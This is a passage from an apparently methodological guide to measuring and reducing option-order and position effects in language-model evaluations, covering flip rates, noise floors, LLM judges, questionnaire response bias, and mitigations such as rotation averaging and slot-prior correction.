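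Hanna and Feng report no flip rate or RStd for voting. Each vote already uses all four rotations of the options, so starting from a different rotation would produce the same four prompts. Measuring a flip rate for the vote would require comparing votes from orders that aren't rotations of each other. The 24 orders of four options form six groups of four rotations, so a full test would need 24 calls per question.

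#### Why Llama's two measures separated

With reasoning, Llama's flip rate on MMLU fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%, while its RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81. This resembles the change from the first row to the second in the RStd example. With direct answers, Llama's accuracy depended noticeably on the correct option's position. With reasoning, its answers changed on about as many questions, but its accuracy was nearly the same wherever the correct option appeared.

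The repeated runs suggest that the cause of many flips changed too. Hanna and Feng sent 100 of the MMLU questions four times in the same order. The table compares the share of these questions with any disagreement to the flip rate for the full set, which also uses four calls per question:

| Model | Direct: four rotations | Four repeats | Reasoning: four rotations | Four repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
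| GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 0% | 13% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 3% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 1% | 34% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 10% | 53% | 27% |

Llama's flip rate was 45 points above the noise floor with direct answers and 26 points above it with reasoning. So although the flip rate stayed the same, reasoning probably reduced the effect of order and added random variation. The same may be true of Qwen. These noise floors are rough estimates, because 27 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 37%.

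The remaining 26 points probably include order effects that differ from question to question. Liu and colleagues found signs of such effects in their own model. Correcting for a position preference shared by all questions did not reduce the gap between the model's average and worst-case accuracy.

#### Flip rates depend on the questions

Llama's flip rate with direct answers was 55% on MMLU and 30% on the easier ARC questions. Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, found the same kind of dependence in Laya, a small decision model that changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions. When they divided the questions into three groups by the model's confidence, the flip rate was 54% in the least confident group, 16% in the middle one and 8% in the most confident.

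*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports much higher figures for Laya. On three other datasets, a single reordering changed Laya's answer in 62% to 77% of comparisons, even though comparing only two orders at a time should give a lower rate. The question sets probably explain much of the gap, since Khan and Logesh L kept only questions on which two calls to another language model agreed. A flip rate from one test set is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another, so evaluators should compare models on identical questions.

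### Using token probabilities

When a provider supplies probabilities, an evaluator can also detect shifts too small to change the chosen answer. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probability of Mercury falls from 90% to 60% and that of Venus rises from 10% to 40%, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

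The effect of reordering also needs to be compared with the noise floor, which is how much the answers change when an identical request is repeated. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, reordering the options changed the decision model Jev's probabilities by an average of 0.168 on TREC, a question-classification dataset, while repeating an identical request changed them by 0.042. On CLINC150, the figures were 0.062 and 0.017. Reordering changed the probabilities about four times as much as repetition did, but the test used only 30 examples per dataset.

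#### The QQ equality

Probabilities are harder to interpret when researchers treat them as the answers of a population. Kang tested this use with a regularity from human surveys called the QQ (quantum question) equality. It takes its name from a model of question order that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory. Suppose respondents answer two yes/no questions, A and B. Let *d*(AB) be the share who give different answers to the two when A comes first, and *d*(BA) the same share when B comes first. The QQ equality is

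*d*(AB) = *d*(BA).

In the Clinton and Gore poll, the shares were 22.1% and 22.5%, even though reversing the questions moved the individual ratings by 7 and 8 points. Kang cites earlier work that found close agreement with the equality in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. Respondents who sometimes repeat their first answer, equally often in both orders, also satisfy the equality exactly, so it does not require anything quantum about people.

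Kang tested 18 question pairs on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, asking each pair in both orders. Kang put each possible first answer into its own conversation before measuring the second answer. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, 5 pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it.

We can learn little from these results about how the model forms its answers, because its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 100%. Kang called a pair saturated if the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. By this rule, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. When the prompt told the model to respond as a person taking a survey, 7 of 8 pairs still were.

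A pair of questions can satisfy the equality even when the answers depend heavily on order. For one pair, when question A came first, the model answered Yes to both questions 38.7% of the time and No to both otherwise. When B came first, it always answered No to both. The two answers never differed in either order, so the pair satisfied the equality perfectly, but reversing the order changed the rate of Yes answers to each question by 39 percentage points.

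Even the 38.7% is an average over the two ways of assigning the letters A and B to the answers. Kang's figures imply about 68% with one assignment and 9% with the other, so the average does not describe a stable tendency. For another pair, *d*(AB) − *d*(BA) was −56 points with one assignment and +92 with the other, for an average of +18.

The probabilities seem to have been read correctly, since the answers Kang sampled from the model in spot checks matched them. But a probability of 99.9% for Yes means that one model is nearly certain to choose Yes, not that 999 out of 1,000 people would. If reordering lowers it to 0.1%, one decision has reversed, although it looks as if almost an entire population changed its answer.

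Before treating token probabilities as a distribution of responses, an evaluator should count how many are above 99% or below 1%, and compare the results across letter assignments. Kang's study covers only one small model and one answer format, so other models may give more varied probabilities. But the instruction-trained models in Armstrong's experiment also gave one answer a probability of at least 99% on about two-thirds of questions.

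### Analysing the results

To compare answers by content, the analysis first converts each letter back to the option it stood for in that prompt. Two artificial sets of answers can test this conversion. If every answer picks the correct option, whatever its letter, accuracy should be 100% and the flip rate 0%. If every answer is the letter A, four rotations should give an average accuracy of 25%, a flip rate of 100% and an RStd of 43.

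The evaluator then **pairs results by item**, comparing conditions or methods question by question. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned before answering MMLU questions, it got 115 right that it got wrong with Direct, and 32 wrong that it got right with Direct. The net gain is 83 questions out of 1,140, or 7.3 points. With two-stage answering, 70 answers changed from wrong to right and 73 from right to wrong, so 143 results changed even though accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The evaluator can use these two counts in McNemar's test to assess whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance. An evaluator who makes many such comparisons should correct for their number, as Hanna and Feng did for 36 per benchmark.

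A bootstrap over items estimates the uncertainty in a measure. It draws questions at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test, keeping all the answers to each question together, and then recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. In the example with 100 questions, resampling whole questions gives a margin of about ±7.3 points around the average accuracy of 72.5%, whereas treating the 400 answers as independent would give about ±4.4.

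**Test whether order changes the effect of the condition.** The main result of an evaluation is often a gap between conditions, and that gap may depend on order. In this illustration, the model chooses a diagnosis from a list, with or without a line of advice:

| | Correct option first | Correct option last |
|---|---|---|
| A (notes only) | 30% | 16% |
| B (notes and advice) | 31% | 25% |
| Gap | 1 point | 9 points |

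The gap between conditions is 9 points in one order and 1 point in the other, so the interaction between order and condition is 8 points. To test it, the evaluator calculates the difference between the two gaps for each case and bootstraps the average over cases. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator reports both gaps along with their average of 5. If the interval runs from −4 to 20, there are too few data to show whether order changes the gap. A significant gap in one order but not the other does not establish an interaction, because the two gaps may still be similar.

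The evaluator should also decide before the run whether to compare effects in log-odds or percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93.1% are the same size in log-odds, so a logistic regression would show no interaction, even though the first rise is more than three times as large in percentage points.

Evaluations should report scores both with unreadable answers counted as wrong and with them left out, and should give the number of unreadable answers for each order and condition. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on MMLU rose from 84.5% to 86.8% when it reasoned, but Hanna and Feng's software failed to read 35 of its direct answers and only 6 of those with reasoning. Among readable answers, accuracy was 87.1% with direct answering and 87.2% with reasoning, so nearly all of the apparent gain may come from formatting. Unreadable answers can also lower the flip rate, since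 a question with only one readable answer cannot show a change.

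## Testing judgements and choices between alternatives

Evaluators often have no answer key when a model rates a defendant's guilt, chooses between two job applicants or picks the better of two essays, so they cannot calculate accuracy. They can still test whether the decision stays the same when the order changes. A decision can pass this test and still be wrong, since a model that always prefers the longer essay will pick the same one in either order.

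### Evidence order in six criminal cases

Bessis and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six Polish criminal cases and asked them to rate guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The cases came from an earlier experiment in which 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys, used the same scale. In some trials, the model rated guilt only once, at the end. In others, it also rated guilt after the first part of the evidence, and that rating stayed in the context when it read the second part.

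The researchers ran 720 trials for each model and prompt, or about 30 for every combination of case, order and rating procedure. With instructions close to those for the human participants, the mean final ratings were:

| | Ratings per case | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
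| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| Humans | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| Humans | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

People and both models rated guilt higher when the incriminating part came last, which is a recency effect. The difference, averaged over the two procedures, was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for humans and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The models' average ratings were almost the same when the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2, so sampling noise does not explain the difference.

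The 0.23 for GPT-5.2 is less reliable than it looks because the program drew the case at random for every trial. The groups therefore contained slightly different mixes of cases, and some cases get much higher ratings than others. With fewer than 200 trials per group, these chance differences typically shift a gap between two means by about 0.25. The researchers' regression adjusts for the case and still shows a clear overall order effect for GPT-5.2. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running every case equally often in every condition.

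Bessis and colleagues treat the order effect as an error, because Bayes' rule gives the same conclusion whichever piece of evidence comes first. They suggest that a model may treat the last part of a case as a reply to the first, having learned that later statements in ordinary writing often update or conclude earlier ones. The last part may also have more influence because it is closer to the question. Their design cannot separate these explanations, since reversing the parts changes both their order and their distance from the question. They suggest adding filler text to tell the two apart.

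#### The effect of rating twice

Asking GPT-4o for an intermediate rating raised its final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part came last. In humans, the intermediate rating made the latest evidence count for more. Their final rating fell by 0.54 when the exonerating part came last and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating part came last. GPT-5.2's final rating barely changed in the first case and rose by 0.33 in the second.

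An interim question can therefore change the judgement an evaluator wants to observe. The cause is unclear. The model may be influenced by its own earlier rating, by having assessed guilt once, or just by having answered a question. Bessis and colleagues propose asking a neutral question halfway through as a control. Another option is to insert a fixed interim rating, as Armstrong did with Yes and No, and compare the final ratings that follow a 3 with those that follow an 8.

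#### Three other prompts

The researchers also tried three system prompts that might reduce the bias. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, the second to take its time and reason carefully, and the third to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case. The table shows how much each prompt changed the order effect, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

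| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Careful reasoning | −0.32* | +0.07 |
| Ready to justify | −0.16 | +0.39* |

The careful-reasoning prompt reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about a fifth but didn't change GPT-5.2's. Asking the model to be ready to justify its answer roughly doubled the order effect in GPT-5.2. No prompt reliably changed how much the intermediate rating influenced GPT-4o, but the legal-expert and justification prompts increased the rating's influence on GPT-5.2.

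These results provide little evidence about written reasoning. Every prompt still required the model to reply with only a number, so it could not write out the reasoning that the prompt asked for. Bessis and colleagues deliberately left out step-by-step reasoning because it would have acted as another intermediate judgement.

A shift in the mean also does not show how many decisions would change. Suppose a tool flags every case rated 6 or higher. A change in rating from 5 to 6 would then alter the decision, but a larger change from 2 to 4 would not. An evaluator who cares about decisions should set the cut-off before the run and report how often each case's rating reaches it in each order.

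### The order of eliciting probabilities

Earlier answers can also make later ones more coherent. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They asked each model to estimate the chance that the man was the doctor, then told it that the man, or in other conversations the woman, had recently performed surgery, and asked for the estimate again. They also asked it to estimate what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either before or after these two questions.

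Bayes' rule connects the estimates. Suppose a model gives the man a 67% chance of being the doctor and believes that 20% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery (illustrative figures). After learning that the man performed surgery, the chance that he is the doctor should be

0.67 × 0.20 / (0.67 × 0.20 + 0.33 × 0.01) = 97.6%.

If no nurses perform surgery, the answer should be 100%. In at least 99% of conversations, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses do, so 100% was nearly always the only answer consistent with their estimates. All 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100% when it had to estimate the shares first, but the median was 95% when the question about shares came last.

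Vitali and Banaji measure the effect with a rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a random answer from one order is higher than a random answer from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. The correlation was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people in the original human study. In a second experiment, about pilots and flight attendants, the order again changed the models' estimates but had no such effect on people.

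Both models are old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current ones. Evaluators still face the problem that a model's probabilities may look more consistent if the test first asks for the probabilities from which the others are calculated. Evaluators should ask for the quantities in the same order as in actual use, or ask for each one in a fresh context if they want to know what the model would answer without the earlier questions and answers.

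### Choosing between candidates

The order of applications can also change which job candidate a model chooses. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) reports that order can lead models to pick a strictly inferior option, and that position biases are typically stronger than gender biases. If a test for gender bias always lists the woman's application first, a preference for the first application could therefore look like a preference for women.

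The direction of the bias depends on the quality of the options. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were weaker. An evaluator who measures position bias on strong applicants therefore cannot use the result to correct decisions about weak ones. If the group includes both strong and weak applicants, the two tendencies can cancel out in the average.

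*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position mainly affected choices between options that the model valued about equally. It estimated these values from the choices that models such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 made between options with different average payoffs and risks. Like a flip rate, a single figure for position bias therefore depends on the share of close pairs in the test set. Evaluators can have the model rate each candidate alone in a fresh context, then report position bias separately for pairs with small and large differences in rating.

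A strong enough pull can also decide choices that should have been easy, which would explain why models sometimes pick a strictly inferior option.

Long lists are a harder test than pairs. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from up to 160 candidates, and most models mainly chose candidates near the start of the list. The researchers reversed the numbering, giving the earliest candidates the highest numbers, to check whether the models were favouring low numbers instead. The models still mainly favoured early positions.

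Testing every order of 160 candidates is impossible, but random orders are enough to detect position bias. If position made no difference, the chosen candidate would come from the first half of the list about half the time. Even if a model shows little bias when comparing two candidates, evaluators should still test it this way before anyone uses it to choose among 160.

### Telling indifference from a reversal

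A model that always picks the applicant listed first may have no preference and use position to break the tie, which does little harm. Or it may have a preference that position overrides. Yin and colleagues classify preferences as robust, fragile or indifferent to separate harmless tie-breaking from distorted judgement.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that when a model always answers "A" or always answers "B" in both orders, it has learned to express indifference this way because the question allows no ties. The main evidence is that averaging the two orders, which turns such pairs into 50–50 preferences, gave better predictions of held-out choices. Order effects were also rarer in larger models.

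Better predictions show that a 50–50 label is useful on average, but not that every such pair is a tie. The next table assumes, for illustration, that first position adds 6 to the log-odds of an applicant:

| Chance of choosing A without any position effect | A listed first | A listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 73% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | 12% | 56% |

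A model with a moderate preference for A gives almost the same answers as one with none. Even a very strong preference raises the average only to 56%. More runs would not help much, because within each order nearly all the answers are the same.

A better test is to give one applicant a small but clear advantage, such as one more year of relevant experience. If the model was indifferent between the two, that applicant should now win in both orders. If the applicant still loses when listed second, the evaluator can keep adding experience until the choice changes. If that takes five extra years, being listed first affects the model's choice about as much as five years of experience, which is easier to interpret than a flip rate.

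The evaluator can also include pairs in which one applicant is at least as good as the other on every stated criterion and better on one. Choosing the weaker applicant is a mistake, so the evaluator can mark these answers right or wrong even though the rest of the task has no answer key.

Allowing ties is a more direct approach. In *The Order Effect* (2025), models compare two answers to the same question in both orders and may reply "No Preference". The test uses 1,958 pairs from WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset with human preferences. In the few-shot version, the prompt includes three demonstrations, one for each possible verdict, to show that a tie is acceptable. If a model declares a tie in both orders, it is probably indifferent. If it chooses a different answer when the order is reversed, position is probably distorting its judgement. But a model may also overuse the tie option when comparisons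 are hard, so the evaluator should run the forced choice as well.

A model with no preference does not have to show position bias. It could choose each applicant about half the time in either order, and a comparison with the noise floor would identify this indifference.

### Model judges that compare two answers

Evaluators often use a language model as a judge, giving it two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* lists positional preferences among the weaknesses of this method. The usual precaution is swapping, or running every pair in both orders.

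Suppose a judge compares answers from systems A and B to 100 questions, with these results (illustrative figures):

| Verdicts over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A wins both times | 45 |
| B wins both times | 25 |
| The first-listed answer wins both times | 24 |
| The second-listed answer wins both times | 6 |

From the same 200 verdicts, an evaluator can calculate four different win rates for A:

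| Win rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | (45 + 24) / 100 | How often does A win if the prompt always lists it first? |
| 51% | (45 + 6) / 100 | How often does A win if the prompt always lists it second? |
| 60% | (69% + 51%) / 2 | How often does A win if the order is random? |
| 64% | 45 / (45 + 25) | How often does A win among pairs with the same verdict in both orders? |

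The 69% and 51% depend on the prompt layout as much as on the systems. The 60% favours neither system, but it counts each of the 30 order-dependent pairs as half a win for A, whether or not the answers were equally good. The 64% leaves out those 30 pairs, which are probably the closest ones, so it doesn't show how A would do on all 100 questions. If a better judge could decide the 30 pairs, A's win rate on all 100 would be between 45% and 75%.

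The clearest report gives the average and the underlying counts: 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 pairs without a stable verdict. If the evaluation has a budget for human reviewers, those 30 pairs are good candidates for review.

The first-listed answer won twice in 24 pairs and the second-listed answer in 6. Random variation alone would make these counts about equal, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests. So this judge favours the first answer, although some of the 30 changes may still be noise.

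Swapping doubles the number of calls, and those calls are sometimes better used on new pairs. With 100 pairs judged in both orders, the 60% has a margin of error of about ±8 points. With 200 different pairs, each judged in one random order, the margin would be about ±7 points. New pairs are therefore slightly better for an evaluator who needs only the average win rate and has enough questions, but only swapping shows which verdicts depend on order.

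#### What averaging hides

Position bias pulls a counterbalanced average towards 50%, and the position-locked dilemmas that Won and colleagues found are an extreme case. Suppose a judge comparing machine-written with human-written text picks the first-listed text in 80% of comparisons, whatever it contains, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the rest. Averaged over both orders, it picks the machine-written text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which makes a strong preference look weak. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which studied whether models prefer machine-written text to human-written text, found that GPT-4 picked the first item in 75% of comparisons of product texts.

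Recent models still differ widely in how often the order of the options changes their choice. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes a future update should improve, for an AI assistant or something else, and presented each pair in both orders. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B were close to order-invariant, while Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice on nearly half of the decisive pairs. The paper counts conflicting choices as a tie and notes that this moves the scores of order-sensitive models towards 50%.

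This matters when comparing models. Suppose two models both choose A in 70% of the pairs where order makes no difference, but 10% of the first model's pairs depend on order and 50% of the second's do. Averaged across both orders, they choose A 68% and 60% of the time. The second model appears to have a weaker preference for A, but only because it is more sensitive to order. These models were choosing attributes rather than grading answers, so evaluators who use one of them as a judge still need to measure its position bias on their own material.

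Averaging over the two orders can even create a pattern that appears in neither. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They used seven kinds of violation, including physical harm and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. If a model ranks these violations, its choices should be transitive, so if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C.

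Reversing the order of the pairs changed the ranking, or the places where the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in both orders at three of the six levels. Requiring identical results is strict, since a ranking of seven items changes if two nearly tied neighbours swap places. But some changes were large. At one level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

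When Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and severity levels, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, it matched none of the rankings from their individual sets of choices. A small illustrative example shows how this can happen:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% | None: A over B, B over C, C over A |
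| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | None: A over C, C over B, B over A |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, B, C |

The model's preferences form a cycle in both orders, yet the averages form a consistent ranking. The average is still a fair estimate of what the model would choose if the order were random. But anyone who claims that a model has a ranking, or a consistent set of values, should check that it appears in each order separately.

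### Response bias in questionnaires

Questionnaires about personality or attitudes have no correct answers either, and the form of the scale can influence the result. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on personality and willingness to take risks, presenting each item in a fresh context. One of the questionnaires has 300 items, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

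The questionnaire measures each trait with items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates the opposite. Someone who worries a lot should agree with one and disagree with the other. A respondent drawn to the high end of the scale agrees with both. Let *F* be the average answer to items like the first, *R* the average answer to items like the second, and *m* the midpoint of the scale. Then

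trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and response bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

Here are two illustrative models on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | *F* | *R* | Trait | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

A questionnaire that contained only items like "I worry about things" would give both models a 4 and describe them as equally neurotic.

Across the five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models but only 9–16% of the variation between people. People who agreed more with one kind of item agreed less with the other (correlations from −0.69 to −0.82), while models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other (0.61 to 0.81). The models' correlations stayed positive after excluding the five models that gave every item the same number. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the 46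 open-weight ones, but still more biased than the average person.

These percentages do not isolate order effects. Meyer and colleagues define response bias as a pull towards one end of the scale, or towards one labeled option, whatever the item asks. On a scale printed from 1 to 5, the last position is also the highest number and the strongest agreement. Reversing the meaning of the items reveals the pull, but not which of these features causes it. To test whether position contributes, an evaluator also has to print the scale from 5 to 1 in half of the runs.

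The percentages also describe variation between models, not the share of each answer that comes from bias. If similar training has given most models a similar personality, traits will explain little of that variation even when the bias in each model is modest. The percentages still matter to an evaluator who ranks models on a questionnaire, because the ranking depends on variation between models.

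The same approach works for choices. In a test of risk-taking, for example, the risky gamble should be option A in some questions and option B in others.

### When order makes little difference

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, an October 2026 study of how models respond when a user disputes their answer, includes an audit of order effects in recent closed models. The models judged whether an action in a short story was morally wrong or acceptable. Software then added a line of pushback from the user and asked again. For 60 stories per model, the researchers replayed the conversation with the options in the first question reversed. They also varied the option order in the final question.

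Most of the results in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* were close to what chance would produce:

| Check | Comparisons with a detectable effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the options in the first question | 5 of 60 | 8.5 points |
| Using different orders in the first and final questions | 4 of 60 | 6.4 points |
| Reversing the options within the final question | 20 of 90 | 23.3 points |

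With 95% intervals, about 3 comparisons in 60 and 4 or 5 in 90 would appear to show an effect even if order had none. Only the last check found clearly more than this, and most of the effects it detected came from GPT-5-mini. That model leaned in opposite directions in free restatements and yes/no questions, and leaned towards the last-listed verdict by 12.9 points when choosing between two lettered options. Averaging over the three formats would have hidden much of this, so evaluators should check for position bias in the format they plan to use.

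Swapping the letters of the two verdicts had no effect. In the models' initial answers, the verdict listed first had an advantage of only 2.1 points. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, showed no effect in either of its order checks.

The choice of stories may partly explain why order had so little effect. In 83% of model-story pairs, the model gave the same initial verdict in all 33 runs, 21 in one order and 12 in the other. The audit therefore shows that order can have little effect on fairly clear moral questions, but the same models could be more sensitive to it when two options are close.

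*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares how models and people choose from a list, either independently or with signs of what others have chosen. When the items appeared in random order and participants chose independently, most models picked from all positions about equally often, while people showed a stronger position bias. In the condition with strong social influence, however, the most popular items came first, so following the crowd and favouring the top of the list would lead to the same choices. The researchers say that separating these two explanations requires an experiment that controls for position bias.

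## Reducing a model's sensitivity to order

Evaluators who find an order effect usually want a score that doesn't depend on one arbitrary order, while developers usually want a system whose answers depend less on order. Both can start by running every question in several orders, but they need to treat the answers differently.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three of its four rotations. An evaluator who averages the four results scores the question at 0.75, the probability that the model is right when one of those orders is picked at random. A developer who takes the most common of the four answers gets the right one, so the question scores 1. If the model is right in only one rotation and gives the same wrong answer in the other three, averaging gives a score of 0.25 and taking the most common answer gives 0.

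The vote's score is correct for a product that also asks the model four times and takes a vote on the answers. If the product asks only once, the score measures a different system from the one people use. Any other correction that the evaluator applies but the deployed product does not has the same problem. An evaluator can still report a corrected score, as long as the uncorrected average appears beside it.

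### Eight methods tested on one model

Besides testing existing decision models, Liu and colleagues trained a small one, based on Qwen3-1.7B, and used it to compare eight methods of reducing order effects. The correct option appeared equally often in every position across their 891,107 training questions. The seven test sets were three knowledge tests, three tasks in which the model identifies a user's request from a list of 60 to 151 options, and Mind2Web, in which it chooses the next element to use on a web page. The accuracy drop is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in percentage points.

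| Method | Calls per question | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Slot-prior correction (PriDe) | 1, and more on 5% of questions | 67.9% | 12.5 |
| A separate temperature for each position | 1 | 68.0% | 10.4 |
| Training on shuffled options | 1 | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Averaging over 2 random orders | 2 | 68.3% | 7.0 |
| Averaging over 8 random orders | 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 |
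| Shortlisting, then averaging over rotations | 5 on MMLU, 98 on CLINC150 | 68.5% | 0 |
| Encoding each option separately | 1 per option, plus 1 | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention, added after training | 1 | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 1 | 67.9% | 0 |

The comparison omits the eighth method, averaging over all rotations, because testing it on the longest lists required too much compute. The comparison is fair because every method starts from the same model and data. But it covers one small base model, and a decision model returns probabilities for the options instead of writing text, so effect sizes may differ in chat models.

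### Averaging and voting over orders

Averaging over orders means asking the model the same question several times with the options rearranged, matching the answers by content, and averaging each option's probability. Voting takes the most common answer instead. It needs no probabilities, so it also works with closed models.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that averaging over every possible order should cancel preferences for both letters and positions. That takes 24 calls for a question with four options, so they used the four rotations instead.

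Rotating the options doesn't remove all of a model's sensitivity to order, because rotations mostly keep the same options next to each other. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, Liu and colleagues' model still had an accuracy drop of 8.7 points with ten rotations, compared with 7.8 points with eight random orders. Random orders worked slightly better here and took less compute.

Voting across orders raises accuracy only a little. Khan and Logesh L found that it raised the accuracy of Laya, the small decision model they studied, from 69.1% to 69.7%, at 4.1 times the computation. Most of Laya's errors were the same in every order, so voting couldn't correct them. Hanna and Feng's rotation voting also added about a point or less to the accuracy of the stronger models.

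A developer can make fewer calls by asking again only when the model is unsure. In Laya's results, the third of the questions on which the model was least confident contained about 70% of those whose answers flipped. Voting on that third alone would take about two calls per question on average instead of 4.1. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because Khan and Logesh L sorted the questions by confidence averaged over all orders, and a single call gives a rougher measure.

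The shortlisting method first asks the model about each option alone, as a yes/no question. The software keeps the best options until their combined probability reaches 99%, with a minimum of three, and then averages over rotations of the shortlist. The original order has no influence on either stage, so the accuracy drop is zero. With 151 options, however, a typical question took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for a single call on the same hardware.

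### Subtracting an estimated slot prior

A cheaper approach is to estimate how much the model favours each slot and correct every answer for it. Zheng and colleagues call their version PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a slot is proportional to two separate factors:

*P*(slot) ∝ prior(slot) × belief(content in that slot).

The software estimates the prior from a random 5% of the questions, without an answer key:

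1. It runs each of these questions in every rotation.
2. For each slot, it takes the geometric mean of the probabilities, which means multiplying them and taking the root. Each option has been in each slot once, so the influence of the content cancels.
3. It rescales the results to add up to 100% and averages them over the questions.
4. On all other questions, it divides each slot's probability by its prior and rescales again.

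The earlier planet example, in which a habit of favouring option A pulled against weak knowledge, gives these figures:

| Slot | Mercury listed first | Venus listed first | Geometric mean | Slot prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 57% | 67% | 69% |
| B | 21% | 43% | 30% | 31% |

Suppose the model then gives A 60% and B 40% on a new question. Dividing by the priors gives 0.87 and 1.29, or 40% and 60% after rescaling, so the corrected answer is B. With four options, the method needs an average of 1.15 calls per question. It requires the model's probabilities for the options, which some providers of closed models do not supply.

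PriDe suits a model that favours the same slot on most questions. Some early models had a strong bias of this kind. On MMLU, Zheng and colleagues measured the 30-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy at 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% with every correct option moved to A, and 41.2% with every correct option moved to D.

In the later test, PriDe made almost no difference on the larger datasets and made results worse on the smaller ones. On CLINC150, it increased the accuracy drop from 10.7 to 16.9 points. It had only ten questions from which to estimate preferences for 151 positions, so the estimates were probably very noisy. Fitting a separate temperature for each position, which requires an answer key, did not help either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the question-specific order effects mentioned earlier, which a shared correction can't remove.

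Their test was hard for PriDe, though, because balanced training data had probably left the model with little shared preference to correct. An evaluator can check RStd before applying PriDe, because a high flip rate with a low RStd suggests that PriDe has little to remove.

PriDe corrects only the probability of the answer's first token, such as the letter A. *Look at the Text*, a 2024 paper on instruction-tuned models, treats the robustness of the written answer as a separate question. If users read the written answer, a score based on corrected letter probabilities may not reflect the answers they see.

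### Scoring options one at a time

A model can't favour a position if it never receives a list. An evaluator can ask "Is Mercury the planet with the shorter year?", ask the same about Venus in a separate call, and choose the option with the higher probability of Yes. This takes one call per option and needs probabilities or some other score. It also prevents the model from comparing the options.

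Zheng and colleagues tried a related method that removes the option letters and has the model select the option's text. GPT-3.5 wrote out its choice in full, and its RStd on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 1.0 while its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 66.7%. For open-weight models, they compared the length-adjusted probability of each option's text. This usually lowered accuracy, so they advise against it. Some position bias could remain because the prompt still listed all the options.

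In separate encoding, one of the eight methods in the table, the model turns each option into a vector without access to the question or the other options. A final step then compares these vectors with a vector for the question. Developers can store the option vectors and reuse them, but accuracy falls by 7.4 points.

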